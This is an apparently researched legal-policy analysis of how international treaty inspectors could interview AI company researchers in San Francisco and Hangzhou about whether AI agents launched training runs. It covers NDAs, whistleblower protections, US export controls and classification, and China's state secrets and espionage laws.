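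The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill on the most capable AI systems, could affect the state protections. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would displace only less strict state laws. That version might leave SB 53's whistleblower rules in place.

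### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. People who report through the proper channels are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary, and nobody can sign these rights away. The directive would help an employee in an AI company's Paris office, but it is unlikely to help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

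EU countries have not designated treaty inspectors as authorities that can receive reports. The directive allows people to go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but a private conversation with an inspector is not a public disclosure. The EU could fix both problems by joining the treaty, writing the treaty's limits into the AI Act and naming the inspection body as a recipient.

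British law may be the most accommodating. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The Act covers breaches of legal obligations under any country's law, and it sometimes protects disclosures outside official channels. For that protection, the employee must usually have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable given who receives it. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore argue that she was entitled to tell a treaty inspector about a breach. An employment tribunal might find it reasonable to tell an inspector from an international body but not an official of a rival state.

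### Whether breaking a treaty limit breaks the law

Most of these laws protect reports of illegal conduct. If the United States had ratified the AI treaty but Congress had not yet passed implementing legislation, a company that let its agents launch runs would probably have broken no domestic law under the reasoning in *Medellín*, even though the Constitution calls treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". A researcher's report about the company would then not be a report of a violation.

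In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues explain that whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

SB 53 and the federal bill also cover serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law, though an unapproved run that trains a small model may endanger nobody. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, including on risks from the models they use internally. If a company's plan promises that a person will approve every agent's training run, breaking that promise violates state law, and a safety employee may report it to the state attorney general. Lying to federal officials about compliance would also be a crime.

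Passing implementing legislation would close the gap for a researcher who answers "yes" but would do less for one who answers "no". Whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting something wrong, and most interviews would presumably find nothing wrong. A researcher who says that agents launched no runs and explains how her team approves runs reports no violation but still reveals confidential information. Inspectors need her answer just as much, because they cannot confirm that a company is complying if they hear only from people who think it isn't.

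Nuclear regulation offers a better model. A federal rule bars nuclear operators from signing agreements that discourage staff from giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission information on potential violations "or other matters" within its responsibilities, so employees can also tell it about a reactor that has no problems.

### Host teams, consent and compulsion

When the host team is in the room, the researcher's answer reaches both a federal official and the foreign inspector. Most of the American laws let her tell the official but not the inspector, so a court could easily protect her disclosure to the official and still treat the inspector's hearing it as a breach. She would be safer if she spoke to the American official alone and he passed on the answer afterwards, but he would need Congress's authority to pass on trade secrets.

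An NDA forbids only unauthorised disclosures, so it mostly stops mattering if the employer consents. Companies already give this consent for American evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment staff (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic says it wants outsiders to see information it can't publish, such as details of its computing power and training (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. For a treaty interview, the company would need to give employees a similar instruction and get permission from its suppliers and customers to disclose any of their secrets that might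 come up.

The arrangement also shows the limits of consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what the treaty inspectors want to know in San Francisco. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This works with METR because the secrets stay with a few trusted people. Redacting a Chinese inspector's report would protect little, because he would already have heard the evidence. In a treaty interview, the company has to exercise its control earlier, when the two governments decide which questions inspectors may ask.

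The researcher has the clearest protection from her NDA when the law compels her to answer. Courts do not let a private agreement defeat a valid subpoena, and most NDAs make an exception for disclosures the law requires. She may have to tell the company about the subpoena so that it can ask a judge to limit the questions. The protection covers only what the order requires her to say, so it would not cover her if she volunteered the training data mixture while answering a question about approvals. A foreign inspector's demand with no American legal authority behind it would not count as legal compulsion.

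### What a statutory override would need to say

The central provision could state that nobody is liable under contract or trade-secret law for truthfully answering a question that the host team has allowed. This would permit disclosure to the inspectors in the interview, protect a "no" as well as a "yes", and apply whether or not the conduct discussed is illegal. The researcher should be able to rely on the host team's decision even if it was mistaken, since she is in no position to judge it.

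A researcher may still refuse an interview because she thinks her NDA forbids it. Gitau and colleagues want the federal whistleblower bill to copy Rule 21F-17 and forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reports, including by keeping agreements that staff could reasonably read as banning them. A treaty statute could protect interviews in the same way and require companies to tell staff about this protection in every new contract.

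It would also need a remedy for retaliation. The whistleblower bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares the employee has not yet received. They propose explicitly including equity, protecting workers whose employers withdraw their visa sponsorship, and covering the staff of outside evaluators. They would also treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company proves otherwise.

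Companies would object that this legalises leaks to a rival government. A disloyal employee would no longer have to copy files secretly, because he could wait for an interview and reveal too much in reply to a friendly question. The host team can reduce that risk by recording the interview and stopping an answer that strays from the question. The override would cover only answers to the approved question, so the company could still sue him for anything else he disclosed. Interviews would be a poor method for a spy, who would have to hand over the secrets in front of an American official. An honest but careless researcher is a more realistic danger, and the government that arranged the interview should bear the losses from her mistakes.

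The companies have a better argument about dismissals. If inspectors interview 30 of the 300 people who can launch large runs in each three-month period, a 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover about one in ten of them at any time. Some of those people would deserve to be fired for unrelated reasons, and the company would have to prove it. OpenAI would face the same burden if its three former researchers had been treaty witnesses. The burden is real, but large AI companies have lawyers and records of why they dismiss people, while a researcher who suspects retaliation usually has neither.

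The override should apply from the moment the treaty entitles inspectors to ask for an interview, whether or not the company consents. The researcher in San Francisco could then agree to an interview without asking her employer, and the company would have to take its objections to the host team. Congress could instead limit the override to voluntary interviews and those the company has consented to, and leave the rest to subpoenas. This would be a mistake if the company could end the protection by withdrawing its consent, because companies with something to hide would be the first to withdraw it.

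## US export controls and classified information

Even if Congress freed the San Francisco researcher from her NDA, she could not tell a foreign inspector everything she knows. US law would treat some of her answers as exports, even though she would be speaking in California. The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products and technology, including many with military uses. The State Department enforces stricter rules for weapons. Separate rules protect classified information, and breaking them can lead to a long prison sentence.

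### How a conversation becomes an export

The EAR define "technology" as, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a person releases technology by discussing it with a foreign person or letting them inspect something that reveals it. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Green card holders and refugees are not foreign persons, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore work in San Francisco on technology that her colleagues may not describe to a visiting Chinese inspector.

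The Commerce Department mostly enforces this rule against employers. In 2014 Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, paid $115,000 to settle charges that it had released controlled technology to a Russian employee. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the department can also fine people who broke the rules unknowingly.

Information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the EAR. Nobody can build anything from knowing that AI agents launched a company's training runs last month, so the researcher can answer the treaty's main question without a licence. The same should be true of a run number or a broad category such as "data". A training recipe is different because another company could use it to develop a similar model. The EAR also covers source code, so the read-only code access that AI Frontiers proposes would need to comply with it. Giving an inspector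 the password would require the same permission as showing him the code.

BIS excludes published information from the EAR, meaning information anyone can obtain without restriction, for example on an open website or at a public conference. It also excludes the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or national security reasons. These exclusions will seldom help in a treaty interview, because the EAR apply to results a company decides to keep secret, and inspectors do not need to ask about results they can read online.

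Most technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs no licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and anything not on it is classified as EAR99. Companies can send EAR99 technology to most countries, including China, without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

### What AI companies know that is controlled

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. The rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required a licence for every country. According to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, officials were to presume refusal for users headquartered outside a short list of countries. The rule also exempted any model trained with less computing than it would take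 to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the uncertainty this caused. The Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule on November 19, 2026, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that nobody had ever enforced it. The new rule deleted the category for model weights and a companion control on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

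The weights rule would hardly have affected interviews, because no researcher can memorize a model's billions of weights. It could have mattered in a whole-lab inspection if the inspectors' accounts gave them access to the weights.

No entry on the control list appears to cover training recipes, data mixtures or methods of supervising agents, so they are probably EAR99. Yet they include the secrets that AI companies most want to keep from Chinese rivals. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with economic espionage and trade-secret theft, not with export violations.

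Some AI company staff know controlled technology, including those who work on chips. Google designs its own AI chips, and OpenAI has been developing one with the chip company Broadcom. The November rule kept licence requirements for exporting technology for the most advanced AI chips to China. In June 2026 the regulations exempted deemed exports from these requirements, so a Chinese engineer could work on such chips in California. A company relying on that exemption now would need to check that the November rule had kept it. Even then, the exemption probably would not cover an interview, because the inspector would report to someone abroad, and taking technology out of the country "in any manner" is an ordinary export. Officials would normally presume that a licence for China should be refused. For certain technology used to make the newest types of transistor, even a deemed export to a Chinese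 citizen required a licence, with an exemption for existing staff but not for visitors.

Technology for developing high-performance computers is also on the list, so an engineer who designs the company's computing clusters has to be more careful than a researcher who only runs jobs on them. A separate rule on Chinese supercomputers covers chips, computers and components, so it would block a shipment of servers but not a conversation about training.

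Interviews with cybersecurity staff would need the most care after the events of 2026. The list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is code that gets past a computer's defences. A licence exception lets companies share this technology widely, but generally not with the Chinese government. If an inspector asks what the agents were testing and the answer is a new way of breaking into servers, the researcher can say that the run was a security test, but might need a licence to explain how the attack worked.

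The Commerce Department could also control training methods at short notice. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, it can put an unlisted technology under temporary control for a year if the technology gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The November rule took effect three days after officials filed it for public inspection, and the comment period runs until January 2027. Treaty drafters should not assume that a training method will still be EAR99 when inspectors arrive.

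### Listed companies and the Chinese military

Sharing technology with some recipients requires a licence even if the technology is unlisted. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and institutes that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and for many of them the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. The department added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, in January 2025.

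Beijing might well staff its inspection team with engineers borrowed from AI companies, who would understand researchers' answers better than most officials. If Zhipu lent an engineer to the team, a researcher would probably need a licence to tell him about a data mixture. She could still tell him without one whether AI agents launched the runs.

The licence rules cover only certain listed items for Chinese military users in general, but everything subject to the EAR for Chinese military intelligence. A researcher cannot be expected to find out whether an inspector works for a military intelligence unit. The government should check the inspectors' employers before it approves them, and the researcher should be able to rely on that approval.

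### Weapons technology

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, along with "technical data", the information needed to design, make, operate or repair them. Disclosing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* points out. An AI company's ordinary research is not on the list, but a model adapted to guide a missile could be.

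In the best-known prosecution, J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. A jury convicted him in 2008, even though he was doing the research at a university, and he received a four-year sentence.

The ITAR are also stricter about nationality. Boston College explains that a release counts as an export to every country where the listener has ever been a citizen or is a permanent resident. Under the EAR, only the most recent country counts. An inspector who was born in China and later became Dutch is Dutch under the EAR but both Dutch and Chinese under the ITAR. American policy is to refuse arms exports to China.

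Under BIS's *Part 716*, which covers CWC inspections, a company's consent to an inspection does not extend to information controlled by the ITAR. Nobody may reveal ITAR-controlled technology to the inspectors, including in interviews, without the US government's authorisation, and the plant must tell the host team about any it knows of.

A manager at a chemical plant can identify controlled information by marking certain rooms and files. At an AI company, the information may be something a researcher remembers from working on both a commercial model and a weapons project. The company would have to identify that person before the interview and explain which subjects to avoid. The phrase "if known" in the regulation also leaves a gap, because a researcher may not realise that a method she learned on a defence contract is technical data.

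### The exception for chemical inspectors

The Commerce Department long ago solved the deemed-export problem for chemical weapons inspectors through a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. The exception, called GOV, covers governments and certain international organisations. Its current text is in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The text expressly allows "oral communication of controlled technology" to foreign members of a CWC inspection team, in the United States or abroad, if the technology relates to an inspection site.

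The exception requires that confidential business information stay protected. For a group of less sensitive military items that the Commerce Department controls, it applies only to a list of close allies. A Dutch chemical inspector could therefore hear some things in an interview that a Chinese colleague could not.

The part on nuclear inspectors is narrower. It lets companies send equipment and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency but does not mention technology, so it is a poor model for interviews. Technology may be left out because the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their own export rules for much nuclear technology.

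An AI inspectorate could not use the chemical provision, which names the OPCW and its convention. Other parts of GOV could help:

- American agencies may export items themselves to carry out a programme with foreign governments or international organisations, if the law authorises the programme and the president controls it by other means. The researcher could answer an American official, which is not an export, and he could pass the answer on.
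- A company may export items to support an agreement between the United States and a foreign government. The agreement must be in force, the responsible agency must give written permission that lists the items and recipients, and the company must have a contract with an agency to provide them.
- Companies may export many items to agencies of allied governments and of Singapore and Taiwan for official use in those governments' territory. This would not help in California. It also excludes any international organisation with a member outside that group, so it could not cover a body that included China.

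The first option fits the arrangement in which an American official asks the questions. Officials may not use it merely to forward something for a private company, but an official carrying out a treaty is doing the government's own work. The second is more awkward because it requires a contract, which a company that dislikes the treaty could refuse to sign. Neither option clearly allows the researcher to speak directly to a foreign inspector without a contract.

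The simplest solution is to add a paragraph for AI inspectors to License Exception GOV, copied from the one for chemical weapons inspectors. The Commerce Department could do this without Congress, but a later administration could delete the paragraph just as easily. Congress could make the permission more durable by putting it in the implementing statute.

### The same interview with a Chinese and a Dutch inspector

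Suppose Congress has not yet passed such a law and GOV has no paragraph on AI. Two inspectors interview the San Francisco researcher separately. The first is a Chinese government official. The second is a Dutch citizen who works for an international body and has never held another nationality.

| What she would reveal | Chinese official | Dutch inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents launched training runs | No licence | No licence |
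| Run numbers or a broad category | No licence | No licence |
| A training recipe or data mixture | No licence, unless he works for military intelligence or a listed company | No licence, unless she knows it will reach one of them |
| Design of an advanced AI chip | Licence needed, and officials would presume refusal | Probably no licence if it goes no further than the Netherlands |
| Technical data on a weapon | State Department approval, which policy is to refuse | State Department approval |
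| Classified information | A crime without official authorisation | A crime without official authorisation |

The Dutch inspector's nationality helps less if China is a member of his organisation. BIS treats an export that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. If the researcher knows that his report will describe the chip and go to Beijing, she should assume that she needs a licence for China. The host team could avoid the need for that licence by reviewing the report for controlled technology before it leaves the country, as long as the inspectors keep the right to report a violation.

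Export law would not stop either inspector from learning whether agents had launched the runs, which is the question that matters for the treaty. At the end of 2026 it would hardly protect the training recipe either. It mainly blocks inspectors from learning about chips, hacking methods and weapons, which they rarely need to ask about. Company lawyers might still tell staff to refuse all technical questions, because a mistake can be a crime and a licence exception written for chemists would not reassure them. The Commerce Department would remove that excuse by publishing a short ruling that lists the approved questions and confirms that they need no licence.

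### Classified work at AI companies

Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's own research is therefore not classified, however dangerous. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts. The government has long maintained that this restriction applies even to private people who work out the information themselves. AI companies encounter it when they test whether their models can help someone build a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic has done such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

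Government contracts bring classified information into AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Some AI company staff hold security clearances and adapt models for classified networks. Details of that work can be classified, including a model's purpose, its training data and sometimes the project's existence.

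A cleared researcher who discusses classified information with an inspector risks a long prison sentence. Wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years. Giving it to a foreign government, with reason to believe that this will help a foreign country or harm the United States, can bring life in prison or, in some cases, the death penalty. Another statute makes it a crime for a federal employee to pass classified information to a foreign government's representative without authorisation, so officials on the host team are also at risk. Use immunity does not help, because it protects people who describe past crimes but does not permit them to commit a new one by answering.

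Cleared staff also sign a lifelong secrecy agreement with the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without submitting it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A statutory override of company NDAs should exempt these agreements, because otherwise the defence and intelligence agencies would probably oppose the treaty.

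As in a voluntary interview without immunity, refusing to answer can reveal information. Here, it can reveal who does secret work and perhaps that the work involves AI agents. Intelligence agencies handle this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. A treaty could do better by having interviewers ask questions that everyone can answer, such as "Leaving aside classified government work, did AI agents choose and launch training runs on your team last month?"

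That wording creates a serious loophole, because a government could move forbidden runs into a classified project. China could do the same by declaring a project secret. A partial solution is to rely less on interviews for classified projects. The two sides could agree on how many advanced chips these projects may use and let inspectors check the number without learning what the chips are used for. Small violations would still be easy to hide, but a cap would stop a country from doing its largest training runs in them.

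### Who can authorise an answer

For technology under the EAR, the Commerce Department decides on licences after consulting the Defense, State and Energy departments. It is supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, which is too slow for a company that has four hours to consent to an inspection. Officials could instead issue licences in advance for a named group of inspectors and an agreed set of questions. Adding a paragraph to licence exception GOV would be better, because it would cover everyone and could take effect on the day of publication.

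The State Department must approve the release of weapons technology. Since 1990 a statute has suspended licences for arms exports to China unless the president reports to Congress that an exception is in the national interest. The president could make that report quickly, but few presidents would want to do so for an interview.

The official who classified a piece of information can usually declassify it, and so can that official's superiors. This can take minutes if they are willing. Sharing it with a foreign government while keeping it classified normally requires a review by several agencies, and nuclear weapons data needs separate approval under the Atomic Energy Act. The president can override most of these procedures. In May 2017, according to press reports, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot, using highly classified intelligence from an ally.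 His national security adviser defended the conversation as appropriate.

Before the interview starts, the host team needs authority to allow answers. An official who must call Washington about each follow-up question will end up refusing most of them. Before each round, the responsible agencies should approve the questions, give the team leader written power to allow specific kinds of answer, and tell cleared staff which projects are off limits. China also restricts technology exports, so its host team would need similar permission for interviews in Hangzhou.

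## China's state secrets law

A researcher in San Francisco can usually tell from her security clearance whether an answer would reveal classified information, but a researcher in Hangzhou may get no such warning. Chinese state secrets do not have to belong to the government, and the lists that define them can be secret. The crime of supplying information to foreigners also covers "intelligence" that nobody has classified.

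### How information becomes a state secret

The main statute is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024), in force since May 1, 2024. It defines state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified by legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period, so sensitivity alone does not make a fact a state secret.

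The law lists seven categories of state secrets, including defence, foreign affairs, economic development, and science and technology. One is a catch-all that lets the national secrecy administration add other matters. AI research fits best under science and technology. Under separate rules from 2015, a scientific matter can qualify if leaking it would make China less competitive internationally in science and technology. A better way of training models could easily meet that test. An admission that a Chinese company had broken the treaty might also count as a foreign affairs matter.

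The full Chinese text, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), sets out three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Damage a leak would do | Usual maximum period | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central and provincial bodies, and large cities such as Hangzhou |
| Confidential | Ordinary | 10 years | The same as for "secret" |

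Officials classify information using a list for each field, rather than applying these broad categories directly. The national secrecy administration (国家保密局), usually with the ministry responsible, draws up the lists, which name the secret items, their level and who may know them. Its classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), forbid officials to set a level higher or lower than the list provides. The person handling a matter proposes the classification, a designated officer approves it, and they keep a written record. The rules also bar officials from classifying trade secrets, information that is already public, and anything the law requires to be public.

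These are real limits, but the researcher cannot check whether officials have kept to them. The lists circulate only "within the relevant scope", and the 2025 rules allow officials to classify a list itself, so nobody outside the system can tell whether any list covers methods for training AI models.

Harmless data can also become secret when combined. If the combined data reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the legal definition of a secret, the body that holds it must protect it and report it to the central department for that field, even if it is not on any list. An AI company that assembles a huge training set from Chinese government records might fall under this rule without realizing it.

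### Unclear cases and classification after the event

The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), set out a procedure for matters that seem to meet the definition of a state secret but appear on no list. The body concerned proposes a level, protects the information and reports it within ten working days. The national or provincial secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide. If two bodies disagree about a matter that is already classified, they must protect it at the highest level either proposes until the dispute is settled.

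Only state bodies and organisations that deal with state secrets can use these procedures. Individual researchers have no right to ask for a ruling, and apparently neither do companies with no classified work. A ruling can also take up to twenty working days, which is too long when an inspector is waiting for the answer to a follow-up question.

Investigators who suspect a leak can have the secrecy administration decide whether the information was a state secret, and at what level. The administration has 30 days, which its head can extend by another 30. Time spent consulting experts does not count toward the limit. The regulations do not give the accused a similar right to request an appraisal.

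In 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper editor in Changsha, emailed a New York website his notes from a staff meeting, where he had heard a summary of a propaganda instruction about the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Secrecy officials certified the instruction as top secret, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, is more worrying for a private company. He had arranged for his employer, a consultancy, to buy a database of Chinese oil wells. According to press reports, officials classified the data only after the sale. A Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2010. Both cases are old, and the 2025 rules put more emphasis on classifying information precisely, but the current law lets officials appraise information after a leak. No prosecution of an AI company employee for leaking state secrets had become public by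 late November 2026, so it is unknown how secrecy officials would appraise facts about AI research.

### Two readings of "work secrets"

The 2024 revision also mentions work secrets, which are matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects". The law leaves the details to separate rules.

Law firms that advise foreign companies saw this as a new risk. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the term is not clearly defined. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* warns that officials could interpret it inconsistently and that it might cover information a company finds through ordinary research. WilmerHale also thinks the law requires every company, including private and foreign ones, to appoint someone to guard state secrets. This seems to be a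 misreading, because the duty falls on "authorities and institutions", which the law defines as state authorities and institutions involving state secrets.

Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* takes the opposite view, that the revision tightens discipline among officials and hardly affects companies. It notes that China's civil service law has required officials to keep work secrets since 2005, and compares these secrets to the "controlled unclassified information" of American agencies. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* takes a middle position, that the law mainly affects agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets but that companies dealing with those organizations should take care.

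The implementing regulations, issued after these comments, support the narrow reading. Central government departments must define the work secrets in their own fields, and the penalty for a serious leak is disciplinary action against the officials responsible.

Work secrets still pose a risk to AI researchers. Companies learn things from regulators, such as the content of unpublished rules or the results of a government safety test. A researcher who tells an inspector about these is unlikely to be punished for leaking a work secret as such, but a court could treat the same information as "intelligence", which is far more serious.

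### When a private AI company holds state secrets

A company that only sells chatbots to the public probably holds no state secrets. It can acquire them in several ways:

- **Government contracts.** An agency that buys classified goods or services must set their level and sign secrecy agreements with the company and the individuals involved.
- **Military work.** A company that researches or produces weapons, or builds classified computer systems, must pass a secrecy review and obtain a special qualification. Its staff on such work must normally be Chinese citizens.
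- **National research projects.** Under the 2015 science rules, officials should consider secrecy when they approve a project and again when they evaluate its results. The 2025 rules also require them to identify the secret parts of a classified project.
- **Authority to classify.** An agency can authorise a company working for it to classify specific matters. An organisation that produces state secrets regularly, which means at least six a year on average over three years, can also apply for this authority.

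WilmerHale worried that delegating the power to classify would leave companies unsure what was secret. The 2025 rules reduce that problem by requiring authorisations to be in writing, normally limiting them to five years, and barring recipients from passing them on.

Most of these routes leave a written record. Classified documents are marked with their secrecy level and how long they must stay secret. Where marking is impossible, the people allowed to know the secret should receive written notice. If the Hangzhou company adapts a model for the army, the staff on that project will know their work is classified. The difficult cases involve the company's own research, which nobody has classified but which officials may regard as a national asset.

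### Duties of staff with access

The law divides people in posts involving state secrets into core, important and ordinary staff. Employers vet them before appointment, train them and have them sign a secrecy pledge. Staff need official approval to leave the country, and officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests.

When these people leave their jobs, they enter a restricted period in which they may not travel abroad or take new work in breach of the rules. The duty to keep the secrets continues afterwards. In *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制*, a Chinese law journal article, 谢 (2021) describes a rocket engine researcher in Xi'an who left a state institute for a private company that offered him about eight times his salary. The institute said he had to observe a two-year restricted period. 谢 criticises letting employers set the restrictions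 themselves, since they can use them to hold on to good staff, and recommends a separate panel to settle disputes. Under the 2024 law, people whose interests suffer because of secrecy should receive appropriate treatment or compensation.

Because of the restricted period, former staff, who are often the most willing witnesses, may be unable to meet treaty inspectors abroad for years.

### Travel limits on AI staff

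Beijing has also begun to control the travel of people who may have no access to state secrets. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before travelling overseas. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Some engineers had already been reporting their travel plans, and in 2025 the authorities advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States.

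On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered families. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary.

The evidence for these controls is reasonably good but narrow. Both reports come from one news agency citing anonymous sources, and the many outlets that repeated them added no independent confirmation. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the May report. Nobody has said how many people the controls cover or whether they include ordinary researchers.

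There is much stronger evidence that new national travel rules exist. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, says that from September 15 the authorities could bar anyone they considered a danger to China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving. In Taiwan, 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026) describes these State Council rules as the legal basis for the tighter controls that followed. The rules cannot explain the controls already reported in May, which presumably rested on older powers or on informal pressure.

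These limits would not stop an interview in Hangzhou, but they would let Beijing block an interview abroad, which is one way to protect a witness. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists outside Iraq and to bring their families out too, so that they could speak without fear. The inspectors do not appear to have interviewed any scientists abroad before the war began. A treaty with China could include a similar right, but Beijing would have to approve each trip, including the family's.

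The travel controls can also be evidence that a researcher knew his work concerned national security. Once officials have told him he needs permission to travel because the work is strategically important, he will find it hard to claim later that he did not know.

### What Article 111 punishes

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person outside the country. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 2001, the sentence depends mainly on the level of secrecy. Supplying one top secret item normally brings ten years to life in prison, one "secret" item five to ten years, and one confidential item or piece of intelligence up to five years. Supplying several items or causing serious damage can raise the sentence, and the gravest cases can bring the death penalty.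 Leaking a state secret to an unauthorised person inside China is a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years.

The court defines intelligence as matters that concern national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not be public under the relevant rules. They do not need to have been classified. Chinese legal commentators have urged courts not to treat every unpublished internal matter as intelligence, but the definition contains no such limit. Once an investigation has begun, the secrecy administration can appraise whether information is intelligence or a state secret.

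Under the interpretation, a person who supplies unmarked information to a foreign body can also be guilty of supplying state secrets if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests. This rule makes sense for a spy who removes the marked cover from a document, but it is much harsher on a researcher who describes an experiment that no official had ever considered.

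Since 2021, the Criminal Law has also set a prison term of up to five years, or more in serious cases, for unlawfully supplying a company's ordinary trade secrets to foreign people or organizations. As in the United States, the company's consent should largely remove this risk, but not the risk under Article 111, because a private company cannot give permission on behalf of the state.

Beijing could, however, authorise a treaty interview without changing the Criminal Law, because Article 111 covers only the unlawful supply of state secrets. The State Secrets Law allows organisations to give state secrets to foreign bodies if they follow the official procedure. The regulations require them to assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and check that the recipient keeps to it.

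### Whether inspectors count as a foreign body

An international inspectorate headquartered outside China would almost certainly count as a foreign body under Article 111, even if China were a member and paid part of its budget. The State Secrets Law applies the same disclosure procedure to organisations that foreign bodies set up inside China, so the procedure would also cover an inspection office in Beijing. Employing Chinese inspectors would not help much, because the researcher would still be giving information to the inspectorate.

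The national verification office that Baker and colleagues suggest would be safer for the researcher. If China set up the office under its own law and hired third-country citizens, the researcher would be answering a Chinese institution. The State Secrets Law allows foreign employees to access state secrets they need for their work, although they too must go through the assessment and sign an agreement. The office would need further approval to send its findings abroad, but the officials who approved the transfer would be responsible for it.

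More simply, the researcher could answer a Chinese official in private, as the San Francisco researcher might answer an American one. The Chinese official could then tell the inspectors whatever the state had approved. The inspectors would learn little about the researcher's own wording, which is often the most useful part of an answer.

China has experience authorising people to answer international inspectors' questions. It has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and there is no publicly known case of a court convicting a plant employee for answering an inspector. Those inspectors ask about chemicals that China has already declared under the convention, so their questions are usually predictable.

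### The wider definition of espionage

The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) now extends espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include stealing "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, or unlawfully supplying them to a foreign body. There is no need to prove that the recipient works for a spy agency. Training logs could be covered even if a court would not consider anything in them intelligence.

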